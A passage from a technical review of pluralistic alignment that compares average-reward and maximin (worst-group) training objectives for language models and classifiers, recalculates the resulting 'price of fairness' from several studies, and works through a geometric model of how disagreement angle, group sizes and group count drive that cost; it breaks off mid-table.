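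The groups conflict only because the policy has limited capacity. It has a single set of four weights for both groups, and the values that suit one group are in the wrong order for the other. A policy with a separate set for each group could serve both perfectly.

In a further test, Ramesh and colleagues moved gradually from the equally weighted average to the full maximin objective by mixing the two. The worst group's loss fell, but the average loss still rose. Only the objective changed, so the comparison is sound, although the loss measures how well the policy fits the preference comparisons, not how satisfied the groups are. Since the groups have the same taste, different values can't explain the rise.

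In another variant, the features were the same for both groups, so the policy could not tell them apart even though their tastes differed. When one group was harder to learn, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, meaning that it chose worse responses for the group that fared worst. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Robust DPO had the lowest reward error of all the methods.

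### Survey answers from five countries

The language-model experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, each with 309 to 712 questions. Every prompt named a country, asked for the opinion of people there and listed the possible answers. The team first fine-tuned the model to give each country's most popular answer, then trained it further with either ordinary or robust IPO, using the most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one.

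Both methods saw the country's name, so robust IPO had no advantage in information. Averaged over five seeds, the results were:

| Outcome | Robust IPO compared with ordinary IPO |
|---|---|
| Worst country's loss | Lower |
| Worst country's accuracy in ranking answers | Higher |
| Gap between the best and worst countries' losses | Smaller |
| Best country's loss | Shown in a chart, with no statement of whether it rose |
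| Average loss over the countries | Not reported |

The preprint and the published version both leave out the average loss, so we can't calculate the price of fairness from this experiment. We can't use the smaller gap instead, because a gap shrinks both when the worst country improves and when the best one gets worse, and these have opposite effects on the average.

Ramesh and colleagues concede in the published version that maximin methods, including theirs, often improve the worst group's performance by lowering the average or the best group's performance. They also say their method offers no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. Both concessions fit the simulated results.

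The comparison has other weaknesses. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the rate for robust IPO ended up twice as high. This is a reasonable way to get the best out of each method, but it means that the objective was not the only difference between them. The test set was also small, with a tenth of the questions, or roughly 30 to 70 per country. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error for one country is between 5 and 8 percentage points. Shared questions and several seeds help, but they don't make up for the small sample.

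Robust IPO increased the weights of the second and fifth groups, whose answers the model had already ranked least accurately before this stage of training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions of any country, so a lack of data would not explain the model's low accuracy there. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the original model found these groups' answers harder to classify, which is again a limit of learning.

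The countries' opinions could not conflict in this experiment, because each prompt names the country. If most Nigerians choose one answer and most Japanese respondents choose another, the model can get both right. A sufficiently flexible model could fit every country's training pairs perfectly. The task also involves knowing what people think more than pleasing them, and describing opinion in Japan correctly does not disadvantage anyone in Nigeria.

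The training data omits disagreement within each country. If 55% of respondents chose one answer and 45% another, the training pairs always favour the first. Ramesh and colleagues aim to match the full distribution of answers, but these pairs record only which answer was most popular. The country label therefore removes the conflict between national majorities, but the views of the 45% remain unrepresented.

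### The precedent in image recognition

Sagawa and colleagues had studied the same objective in classifiers, under the name group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), to stop models from relying on misleading patterns. In their Waterbirds dataset, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can score well on average by looking at the background. It then fails on waterbirds photographed over land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the rarest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, and the rarest group is pairs that contain such a word even though the second sentence follows from the first.

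At first, the robust objective made little difference on two of the three datasets because the networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the same model nearly minimizes both the average and the worst-group loss. The lemma on group-conditioned policies holds for a similar reason, but here the reasoning applied only to the training data. On new images from CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both had an average accuracy of about 95% but classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. Group DRO did help on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% under ordinary training.

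Group DRO helped much more when the team used strong regularisation, either a large penalty on the size of the parameters or early stopping, to keep the model from memorising its training data. The model could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which errors it made. With the penalty, the worst group's accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% under ordinary training and 86.7% under group DRO. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

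The table gives the results after the team had searched over penalties and stopping times for each method.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while the worst group gained 11 to 41 points. The true drop in the average was probably a little larger, because the team stopped training each model at the point where its worst group did best on validation data, so the ordinary models weren't tuned for the highest average. Other models in the same paper reached averages of 97.4% on Waterbirds and 95.8% on CelebA. Compared with those, the drops are 3.9 and 2.9 points.

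Giving the groups equal weight recovered much of the benefit on the two image datasets, where the worst groups reached 88.0% and 83.3% accuracy. On MultiNLI, it left the worst group at 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the maximin solution also minimizes the average loss under some set of fixed group weights. They also give a non-convex example in which no fixed weights work. The lowest possible worst-group loss in that example is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average gives a worst-group loss of 1.0.

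Group DRO lost average accuracy in these cases because it had to learn about the rare groups from few examples, with a model that had to be kept from memorising them. The losses did not come from conflicting values, since the background doesn't change whether a bird is a waterbird, and a perfect classifier would be right about every group.

Later researchers applied the idea to language models. Ramesh and colleagues describe DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and co-authors for choosing the mix of topics in pretraining data. The developer trains a small model to find how much weight each topic needs, then trains a larger model with those weights.

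### Telling a conflict of values from a limit of learning

The remedy for a price of fairness depends on its cause. More data, a larger model or longer training can reduce a loss that comes from the limits of learning, but not one that comes from giving a single answer to groups that want different things, such as a long answer and a short one.

Four training runs would largely show whether the loss comes from conflict between the groups or from limits in the model, its training or its data. The developer would train a group-blind model and a group-conditioned model, each once for the average and once for maximin, on the same group rewards. If the price of fairness is high without the group label and close to zero with it, the groups want different things and the label resolves the conflict. If the price stays high with the label, the developer can train a separate model for each group. If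 those models serve their groups much better than the shared model does, the shared model lacks capacity or its training went badly. If they do no better, scarce data is a likely cause. Ramesh and colleagues ran only group-conditioned models in their language-model experiment, so it can't show how much including the country's name lowered the price.

The label also has to be available when the model answers. Sagawa and colleagues assumed their classifiers would not have it. Ramesh and colleagues assume known groups and suggest clustering or expert advice where the groups are unknown. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Group Preference Optimization*, use a few examples of a group's preferences to steer the model towards that group. Their method has no maximin objective. If the lemma's conditions held, it would not need one, because the policy that serves each group as well as possible would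 also be the fair one.

A group label can't help when a model writes a single text for every group, such as a notice for a whole town or a summary for a committee whose members disagree. Even if every reader's group is identified, the model may still have to favor some groups over others.

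## What do direct comparisons of the two objectives show?

A committee that needs one agreed text is a good place to compare the two objectives, because its members can't each have a separate version. Real people judged the results in only one of the comparisons here, and they gave similar ratings to statements chosen for the highest average agreement and statements chosen for the highest minimum agreement. The other comparisons use predicted survey answers, simulated groups, image and text classifiers, or competing aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness. We can calculate a price of fairness from some of these, and it ranges from 0.6% to 5.2%. None gives a reliable price for a language model that serves groups of real people.

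### Consensus statements for people who disagree

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, then wrote statements that each group might accept. Across training and testing, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups of four or five.

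The model read the members' opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then took one member's opinion at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. To combine the predictions, the team used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily inequality counts against a statement. The formula is the average at $\alpha=0$. It becomes the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which ranks statements in the same order as the product of the utilities, and it approaches the lowest value in the group as $\alpha$ grows further. Suppose that three of four members rate a statement 7 and the fourth rates it 2, while everyone rates another statement 5. The averages are 5.75 and 5, and the geometric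 means are 5.12 and 5, so both rules rank the divisive statement higher. The minimum rule ranks the other statement higher.

Bakker and colleagues selected statements using three rules, the average, the product and the minimum, and asked the members to rate the selected statements from 1 to 7. For all three rules, the same model wrote the candidates and the same reward model scored them. The KL distance from the unranked model was also the same, because each rule picked the best of 16 different candidates.

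No rule reliably beat the others, even on its own measure. The team compared each pair of rules on each of the three measures, for nine comparisons in total. Only one 95% interval excluded an even split. In that comparison, statements chosen for the average tended to have higher minimum agreement than statements chosen for the minimum, the opposite of what was expected. With nine independent comparisons and no true differences, at least one interval would exclude an even split 37% of the time, so this result may be due to chance.

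Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements for average satisfaction already helps the least satisfied member. On questions that divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the statement chosen this way in 40.8% of rounds (95% interval 35.4% to 46.2%), compared with 31.9% (26.8% to 36.9%) without the selection step. Many questions also involved little conflict. In one of the main evaluations, everyone who took a side took the same one on about half of the questions.

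Errors in the reward model may explain the rest. Suppose a rule picks from 16 candidate statements for an idealised group of four whose agreement varies independently from one statement to the next. If the predictions are perfect, the minimum rule raises the least satisfied member's agreement by about 0.28 standard deviations compared with the average rule, and lowers the average by 0.18. If the predictions correlate at 0.7 with people's actual agreement, the gain shrinks to about 0.06. At 0.5 the gain disappears, while the average is still 0.09 lower. The lowest of four predictions is often low because of an error, and the minimum rule relies on that prediction alone, whereas errors partly cancel in an average.

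This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that both groups lost when learned scores replaced true ones. It need not contradict the proof in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that utilitarian and egalitarian training have the same statistical rate, from which the paper concludes that the choice between them has little to do with how hard the rewards are to learn. A statistical rate describes how fast the error shrinks as data accumulates, so two methods with the same rate can still differ a good deal at any given amount of data. The proof also measures each method's error on that method's own objective.

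The British participants were, however, more likely to dissent from a statement when the model had written it from other members' opinions but not theirs. A general assistant nearly always has to answer without having read all its users' opinions. The null result is therefore good evidence about small groups whose views the model knows, but much weaker evidence about a model that serves millions of strangers.

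### Survey answers from many countries

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained three small language models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on the average of several groups' rewards and, separately, on the minimum. They used two collections of survey questions. The groups are countries in one collection and demographic groups within the United States in the other. For each question, the model states what share of people would choose each answer, and a group's reward is higher when these shares are closer to the group's own.

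The country task uses data from the same collection as Ramesh and colleagues, but their prompts named the country, so the model could be right about all five countries at once. Here every group scores the same response. In the team's earlier study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, the prompt asks only what "a typical group" would choose. If opinion in Japan and Nigeria differs, a single response can't match both, so the two objectives can conflict.

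Suppose, for example, that 80% of people agree with a statement in two countries and 20% agree in a third, and that the reward for each country is one minus the distance between the model's figure and the country's. Maximizing the average reward gives the median country's figure, 80%, and rewards of 1, 1 and 0.4. Maximin gives the midpoint between the extremes, 50%, and a reward of 0.7 for every country. The third country's reward rises by 0.3, but the average falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so the price of fairness is 12.5%. With only two countries, the average would not fall, because every figure between theirs gives the same average.

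In this example, a model that knew nothing and answered 50% to everything would score 0.7, the same as the maximin policy. The maximin policy's raw average is only 12.5% lower, but that difference is the whole benefit of training over the uninformed model.

The earlier study also applies maximin in an unusually strict way. It takes the lowest reward on each question, whereas the objective defined at the start compares the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose that there are two questions, that country 3 is the outlier on one of them, and that country 1 is the outlier on the other:

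| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Mean over countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first statement | 80% | 80% | 20% | |
| Agree with the second statement | 20% | 80% | 80% | |
| Mean reward, average objective | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean reward, minimum on each question | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under the average objective, the policy answers 80% both times. Its two worst-off countries each get a mean reward of 0.7, and no other pair of answers can give both of them more. The policy is therefore already optimal under maximin, and the price of fairness is zero. Taking the minimum on each question lowers the average by 12.5% and helps nobody, so an experiment that uses this per-question minimum can overstate the price of fairness. The per-question minimum makes more sense for the British groups, because a person who objects to a joint statement on taxes gains little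 from liking a different statement on speed limits.

The formulas in the earlier study have a further problem. The study prints two of its six rewards as distances, for which lower numbers mean a better match, so the minimum picks out the group that the model serves best. The team presumably reversed the sign before training, and the later paper puts every measure on a scale where higher is better.

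Srewa and colleagues conclude that averaging neglects the worst-served groups and that taking the minimum lowers overall alignment. Their headline figure, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group over averaging, comes from a third method that adapts the groups' weights during training. It is also the best result among several combinations of model, task and reward. The figure doesn't measure how much the minimum rule helps the worst group or how much it lowers average satisfaction. The adaptive method kept a higher average than the minimum rule in most of the combinations, which suggests that the minimum rule lowered the average more than necessary.

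The conflict between countries may also have been mild by the end. The team measures fairness with an index,

$$FI=\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation of the groups' rewards}/\text{their mean})^2},$$

averaged over questions. The adaptive method finished the country task with an index of at least 0.999, so the countries' rewards on a question typically had a standard deviation of only about 3% of their mean. When rewards are that close together, the worst-off country usually can't be far below the average, and maximin has little left to gain.

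All these rewards come from another model that predicts how each group would answer, and nobody in the surveyed countries rated a response. As in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the task is to describe people's opinions rather than to write responses they like.

The British study found no difference between the objectives, while Srewa and colleagues found that prioritizing the worst-off group lowered average satisfaction. Their different methods may explain this. The British study chose among 16 drafts, so its outputs stayed close to what the model would have written anyway. Srewa and colleagues used PPO, which can change a model much more over many updates. That gives the objective more room to affect the result, but also creates more opportunities for training to go wrong.

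### Competing aims in place of groups

Several experiments replace groups of people with qualities of a response. This is easier, because reward models for qualities such as helpfulness already exist, but the results are harder to interpret. A person can want an answer to be both helpful and harmless, so a lower helpfulness score doesn't mean that one group has lost out to another. The reward models also use unrelated scales, so calling one quality the worst off is rather arbitrary.

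Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, come closest to a full comparison. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and combined the three rewards with

$$\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\right).$$

This $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction from that in the British study. The formula gives the average at $\alpha=0$, approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ becomes very negative, and approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ becomes very large. Park and colleagues tried five settings, including the average and the minimum. They illustrate the results with sample summaries instead of scores, so a loss cannot be calculated.

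Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give scores for two maximin methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but not for a matching model trained on the average. Their own method scored 1.097 for harmlessness and 1.297 for humour, while MaxMin-RLHF scored 1.530 and 1.146. MaxMin-RLHF therefore has the higher minimum, which is the criterion they set, although they describe their own method as better. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their method had the higher minimum, at 0.034 against −0.135. In both cases, the method with the higher minimum also had the higher average. The two methods share an objective, so these differences reflect how well each one optimised it.

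Xiong and Singh's approach does suggest a cheap way to run the missing comparison. It relies on an earlier result about policies trained separately for each reward. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward $i$ and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, then the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

This follows from the closed-form solution in the first section, because multiplying the policies adds their rewards in the exponent. The maximin policy also has this form for some set of weights, as long as the policy can assign any probabilities. An experimenter could train one policy per group, combine them with equal weights for the average objective, and search for the weights that give the maximin policy. Xiong and Singh search in seven rounds of 100 samples each, without further training. Both arms would then use the same group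 policies, which would remove most of the differences that spoil other comparisons.

### The prices that can be recalculated

Wang and colleagues reported win rates for MaxMin-RLHF and for an equal-weight merger of three single-aim models. Because the merger approximates the average objective, comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much average satisfaction is lost by favoring the worst-off group. The same calculation can be done for the classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues using accuracy, which has a natural zero. The table lists these figures with the other comparisons.

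| Comparison | Groups | Average lost | Worst-group gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Four or five people per statement | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Ramesh and colleagues, simulation | Two groups with the same taste | Average loss function rose | Worst group's loss function fell | Not defined for a loss function |
| Wang and colleagues, $\beta=0.1$ | Three aims | 2.8 points | −0.2 points | 5.2% |
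| Wang and colleagues, $\beta=0.5$ | Three aims | 0.3 points | −3.9 points | 0.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Kinds of photograph | 3.5 points | 27.7 points | 3.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Kinds of photograph | 2.0 points | 41.1 points | 2.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, MultiNLI | Kinds of sentence pair | 1.4 points | 11.3 points | 1.7% |

The two figures from Wang and colleagues do not measure the price of fairness, because the maximin model had a lower minimum as well as a lower average. The two models had also learned from different sources, so the differences between them may not be due to the objectives.

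The classifier results are cleaner. The price of fairness is only 4.0% on Waterbirds and 3.0% on CelebA, even against the highest averages reported for any model in the same paper. But those losses came from limits in how well the models learned, so there is no reason to expect the price to be as low when people want opposite things from a chatbot.

The table leaves out Chakraborty and colleagues' main results because their baseline was a pooled reward model rather than a policy trained on the average of the groups' rewards.

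### Real annotators and simulated ones

Maximin can only differ from the average if the groups' learned rewards differ. Park and colleagues tested whether real annotators' rewards differ, using the five people who had labelled the most comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each contributed 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reward models adapted to each person, or to two clusters of people, predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled model ($p<0.006$). Annotators therefore have individual preferences that a reward model can learn, even on a task as narrow as summarising a post. Park and colleagues did not train a policy for these five people, and their test of the average and the minimum used the three quality scores instead.

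More diverse annotators may not make a dataset a better test if the responses they compare are too similar. PRISM contains conversations about values with a demographically balanced set of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, calls PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before Community Alignment. The paper tests whether four standard training methods can learn from PRISM to favour traditional or secular values, and survival or self-expression. The methods struggled because the responses in PRISM were too similar. If both responses to a question about marriage take a secular view, a traditional annotator can only choose between them on style.

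Reward models trained on such comparisons would give the traditional and secular groups nearly the same rewards, so the average and maximin policies would be nearly identical too. The measured price of fairness could easily be misleadingly close to zero, since the two groups might disagree strongly about responses they were never shown. Before comparing objectives, an experimenter should check that the groups' reward models rank some responses differently.

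Simulated annotators avoid that problem, but small choices in the simulation can determine the result. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three groups of 20 raters who judge responses to 20 prompts. One group prefers responses of 20 to 35 words, another prefers technical answers of 40 to 60 words, and the third prefers responses of 60 to 90 words. The paper's method changes how the reward is learned, but its groups are still a useful example for choosing an objective.

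Suppose an answer fully satisfies a rater if its length is in the rater's preferred range, and otherwise not at all. A technical answer of exactly 60 words then satisfies two of the three groups. Under the average objective, the model always writes 60 words, which satisfies two thirds of the raters but never the group that wants short answers. Under the maximin objective, it alternates between 60 words and a short answer, so each group is satisfied half the time. The price of fairness is 25%, the theoretical maximum for three equal groups. If the technical range had stopped at 59 words, no answer would have satisfied two groups, every mixture of preferred lengths would have had the same average, and the price would have been zero.

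Real annotators can also exaggerate their views to influence the combined result. Park and colleagues give an example in which labellers state how likely they think each of two answers is to be the better one. One labeller honestly gives the first answer 60%, and all the others give it 20%. A minimum rule takes the lowest figure anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to sum to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone labeller exaggerates and reports 87%, the combined figure rises to 60%, matching that labeller's true view, however many others there are. Under a plain average with ten labellers, the same exaggeration would raise the combined figure only from 24% to 27%.

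Simulated annotators never exaggerate in this way, so experiments that use them can't detect the problem. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for how their reports affect everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy. A simpler precaution in an experiment would be to collect the ratings before telling anyone how the developer will combine them.

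## What makes the loss small or large?

The prices of fairness calculated from experiments range from 0.6% to 5.2%, far below the 44.4% that is theoretically possible in a population split 90 to 10. A simple geometric model helps explain how both can be right, though it is an illustration rather than a finding about any real system.

### Two groups pulling in different directions

We describe each response by a list of numbers $y$, such as its length, formality and level of detail. The reference model's responses follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred at zero, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Training moves the centre to a new point $\mu$ without changing the spread. The KL divergence from the reference model is then $|\mu|^2/2\sigma^2$, so a fixed KL budget lets the centre move up to a fixed distance in any direction, which we set to 1.

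Each group has a linear reward, $r_u(y)=a_u\cdot y$, where $a_u$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction the group wants responses to change. A group's average gain over the reference model is $a_u\cdot\mu$. If the developer uses the whole budget, this gain equals the cosine of the angle between the group's arrow and the shift $\mu$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two groups' arrows, and $w$ the larger group's share of the population.

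The average gain is $v\cdot\mu$, with $v=wa_1+(1-w)a_2$. It is highest when the shift points along $v$, and the best average is then the length of $v$:

$$|v|=\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\cos\theta}=\sqrt{1-2w(1-w)(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

For maximin, note that the smaller of two gains can't exceed their mean. The mean is the equal-weighted average, so setting $w=\tfrac12$ in the formula shows that it can't exceed $\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$, which equals $\cos(\theta/2)$. A shift halfway between the two arrows gives both groups exactly this much, so it is the maximin policy. Therefore

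$$\text{price of fairness}=1-\frac{\cos(\theta/2)}{\sqrt{1-2w(1-w)(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

With two groups of equal size, the price is zero at every angle below 180 degrees, because the average also favours the halfway direction. With a 90:10 split, it rises quickly with the angle:

| Angle | Larger group, average objective | Smaller group, average objective | Each group, maximin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
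| 30° | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2.2% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 9.2% |
| 90° | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 21.9% |
| 120° | 0.99 | −0.41 | 0.50 | 41.5% |
| 150° | 1.00 | −0.83 | 0.26 | 68.2% |

At small angles the price is roughly $(2w-1)^2\theta^2/8$, with $\theta$ in radians, so mild disagreement causes very little loss, and halving the angle cuts the price to about a quarter. Beyond 90 degrees, serving the larger group fully leaves the smaller one worse off than under the reference model. The classical bounds no longer apply directly there because they assume that no utility is negative, and the price passes 44.4% at about 124 degrees.

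These figures compare policies at the same distance from the reference model. If a developer fixes the strength of the KL penalty instead, the maximin policy stays closer to the reference model, because a compromise direction yields less reward per unit of distance. At 90 degrees with a 90:10 split, the measured loss would be 39.0% instead of 21.9%.

Outside the Gaussian case, the same formulas hold approximately for any reference model when the KL budget is small and both groups' rewards vary equally. Here $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between the two groups' rewards across responses to the same prompt. A developer could estimate the angle before training any policy by sampling responses and scoring them with both groups' reward models. If the reward gaps between pairs of responses also follow a bell curve, the groups prefer different responses in a share $\theta/180°$ of pairs, which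 is one third at 60 degrees and half at 90.

### How far apart are real annotators?

The angle between two groups' rewards is small when the groups want mostly the same things. Suppose each group's reward has a common part, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers, and an unrelated part of its own that is half as strong. The angle is then 37 degrees, and the price of fairness with a 90:10 split is 3.4%.

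An experiment with people from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, suggests that the common part of people's preferences is large. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. They trained a second version that also learned a short code for each participant, which was added before that person's prompts. Two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk with both versions and two other models, without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained versions to the generic model, but the personalized version did only marginally better than the pooled one. Training had made both versions more flattering, more verbose and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, which suggests that many participants reward the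 same things.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found something similar in the original PRISM ratings, which cover 29,347 first responses rated by 1,396 people. Information about the individual rater improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. The small gain from individual information doesn't prove that people agree. Participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations per person was too little data to estimate those differences well.

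PRISM's design may also have hidden part of the disagreement. Its researchers told the models to keep responses under 50 words, so participants who wanted a long explanation rarely saw one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey that gave 15,000 people in five countries a wider choice. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Researchers had prepared three of them, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

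People's choices varied widely within every country. Each participant's score was the average position of the answers they chose, and the scores clustered around "balanced". A participant could get that score by choosing balanced answers, or by choosing the traditional answer half the time and the secular one the other half. If most participants like balanced answers, a balanced answer would be a good compromise and the loss would be small, but participants who switched between traditional and secular answers might dislike it.

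Ordinary sampling from language models would have missed much of this variety. A set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. When researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. An angle estimated from similar answers will therefore usually be too small.

The loss also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If opinion varies more within countries than between them, the average rewards of two countries can be close even though people within each country disagree strongly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that in some datasets individual tastes may account for more of the variation than demographic groups do. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that requests for shorter answers are more useful than stated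 priorities for grouping people by their taste in length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. Participants' stated priorities, such as how much they valued creativity or safety, did not predict that weight.

Noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because it makes people with the same taste appear to disagree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators judged some pairs of responses twice, in separate sessions, and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but 58.6% of their slight ones. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, slightly more often than these annotators agreed with themselves, although the tasks were different.

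Two people with identical tastes and this level of consistency will disagree about 32% of pairs. Anyone who mistook that disagreement for a difference in taste would infer an angle of 58 degrees and a price of fairness of 8.5% for a 90:10 population, when the true price is zero. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79% for the repeat rate, but studies of group disagreement need repeated judgements as a baseline.

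A developer can also measure the angle inside a reward model. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) takes pairs of responses that differ on some quality, subtracts the activations for the worse response from those for the better one, and averages the differences to get a direction. Two directions are classed as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. In the two-group model with a 90:10 split, the price is below 9.2% for aligned rewards, 16% to 29% for orthogonal ones, and above 32% for conflicting ones. The library is designed to compare separate terms of a reward, but the same procedure could compare annotator groups. The angle doesn't account for how much the reference model's responses vary in each direction, so the correlation across sampled responses is a better guide to the price.

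Some studies measure how far a reward model's opinions are from a group's, rather than how far the groups' opinions are from each other. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics, and that instructing the models to take a group's side was not enough to fix this. This is a reason to learn separate rewards, but it doesn't give an estimate of the loss in average satisfaction, because a model can match two groups poorly even when they agree with each other.

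### Group sizes and the number of groups

In the two-group model, the loss in average satisfaction grows as the larger group's share of the population grows, because a policy that follows that group then satisfies more people. The maximin policy stays the same regardless of group size. When the groups' preferences are 90 degrees apart, it gives each group a satisfaction of 0.71 whether the split is 50:50 or 99:1.

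| Larger group's share | Best average at 90° | Average under maximin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.9% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 21.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 28.6% |

The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups from 1:1 to 10:1, but it doesn't test the prediction that maximin lowers the average more when group sizes are less equal. The results seem to show the opposite. With the groups weighted 10 to 1, the MaxMin-RLHF model has a higher average win rate than the model trained on pooled 10:1 data on all three datasets, by 3.5, 1.4 and 2.6 points. But the imbalance changed the pooled model's training data as well as the weights, and pooled training does not maximise the average. Testing the effect of group size alone would require keeping the reward models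 fixed and training a new policy to maximise the average for each set of weights.

Adding groups lowers the satisfaction each can have, even when it does not raise the price of fairness. If $n$ equally large groups want $n$ unrelated things, the best compromise gives each group a satisfaction of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.45 for five. Maximizing average satisfaction leads to the same compromise, so the price of fairness is zero. If three of the five groups want the same thing, they act as one group with 60% of the population, and the price of fairness rises to 13.0%.

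The combination of one large group and several small ones is more expensive. Suppose that the larger group keeps 90% of the population and the rest splits into equal groups that all want unrelated things:

| Small groups | Best average | Each group, maximin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 21.9% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 36.0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50.4% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 64.9% |

A new group has this effect only if existing compromises serve it badly. Suppose two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart and a third group's arrow lies halfway between them. The existing maximin policy already gives the third group a gain of 1, so the policy stays the same.

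A small simulation that doesn't involve language models shows the effect of a shared budget. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), an agent moves between locations that reward different groups. The agent earns the highest total reward by going to a location that rewards one particular group and staying there. As the researchers raised the minimum reward that every group had to receive, the total fell, until all the groups received the same amount. The researchers built this conflict into the simulation, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common such conflicts are among people.

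### One group that is hard to satisfy

The calculations so far assume that all groups have rewards of equal strength. Without this assumption, a single group can make maximin very expensive.

Suppose that five equally large groups want unrelated things. If the developer served only one group, each of the first four would gain 1, but the fifth would gain only 0.1. Let $s_u$ be this maximum gain for group $u$. To give every group the same gain $t$, the policy has to move a distance $t/s_u$ in each group's direction. The squares of these distances must add up to 1, so

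$$t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_u 1/s_u^2}}.$$

For the first four groups alone, $t$ is 0.5. When the fifth joins, the sum rises from 4 to 104 and $t$ falls to 0.098:

| Policy | Each of the first four groups | Fifth group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin without the fifth group | 0.50 | – |
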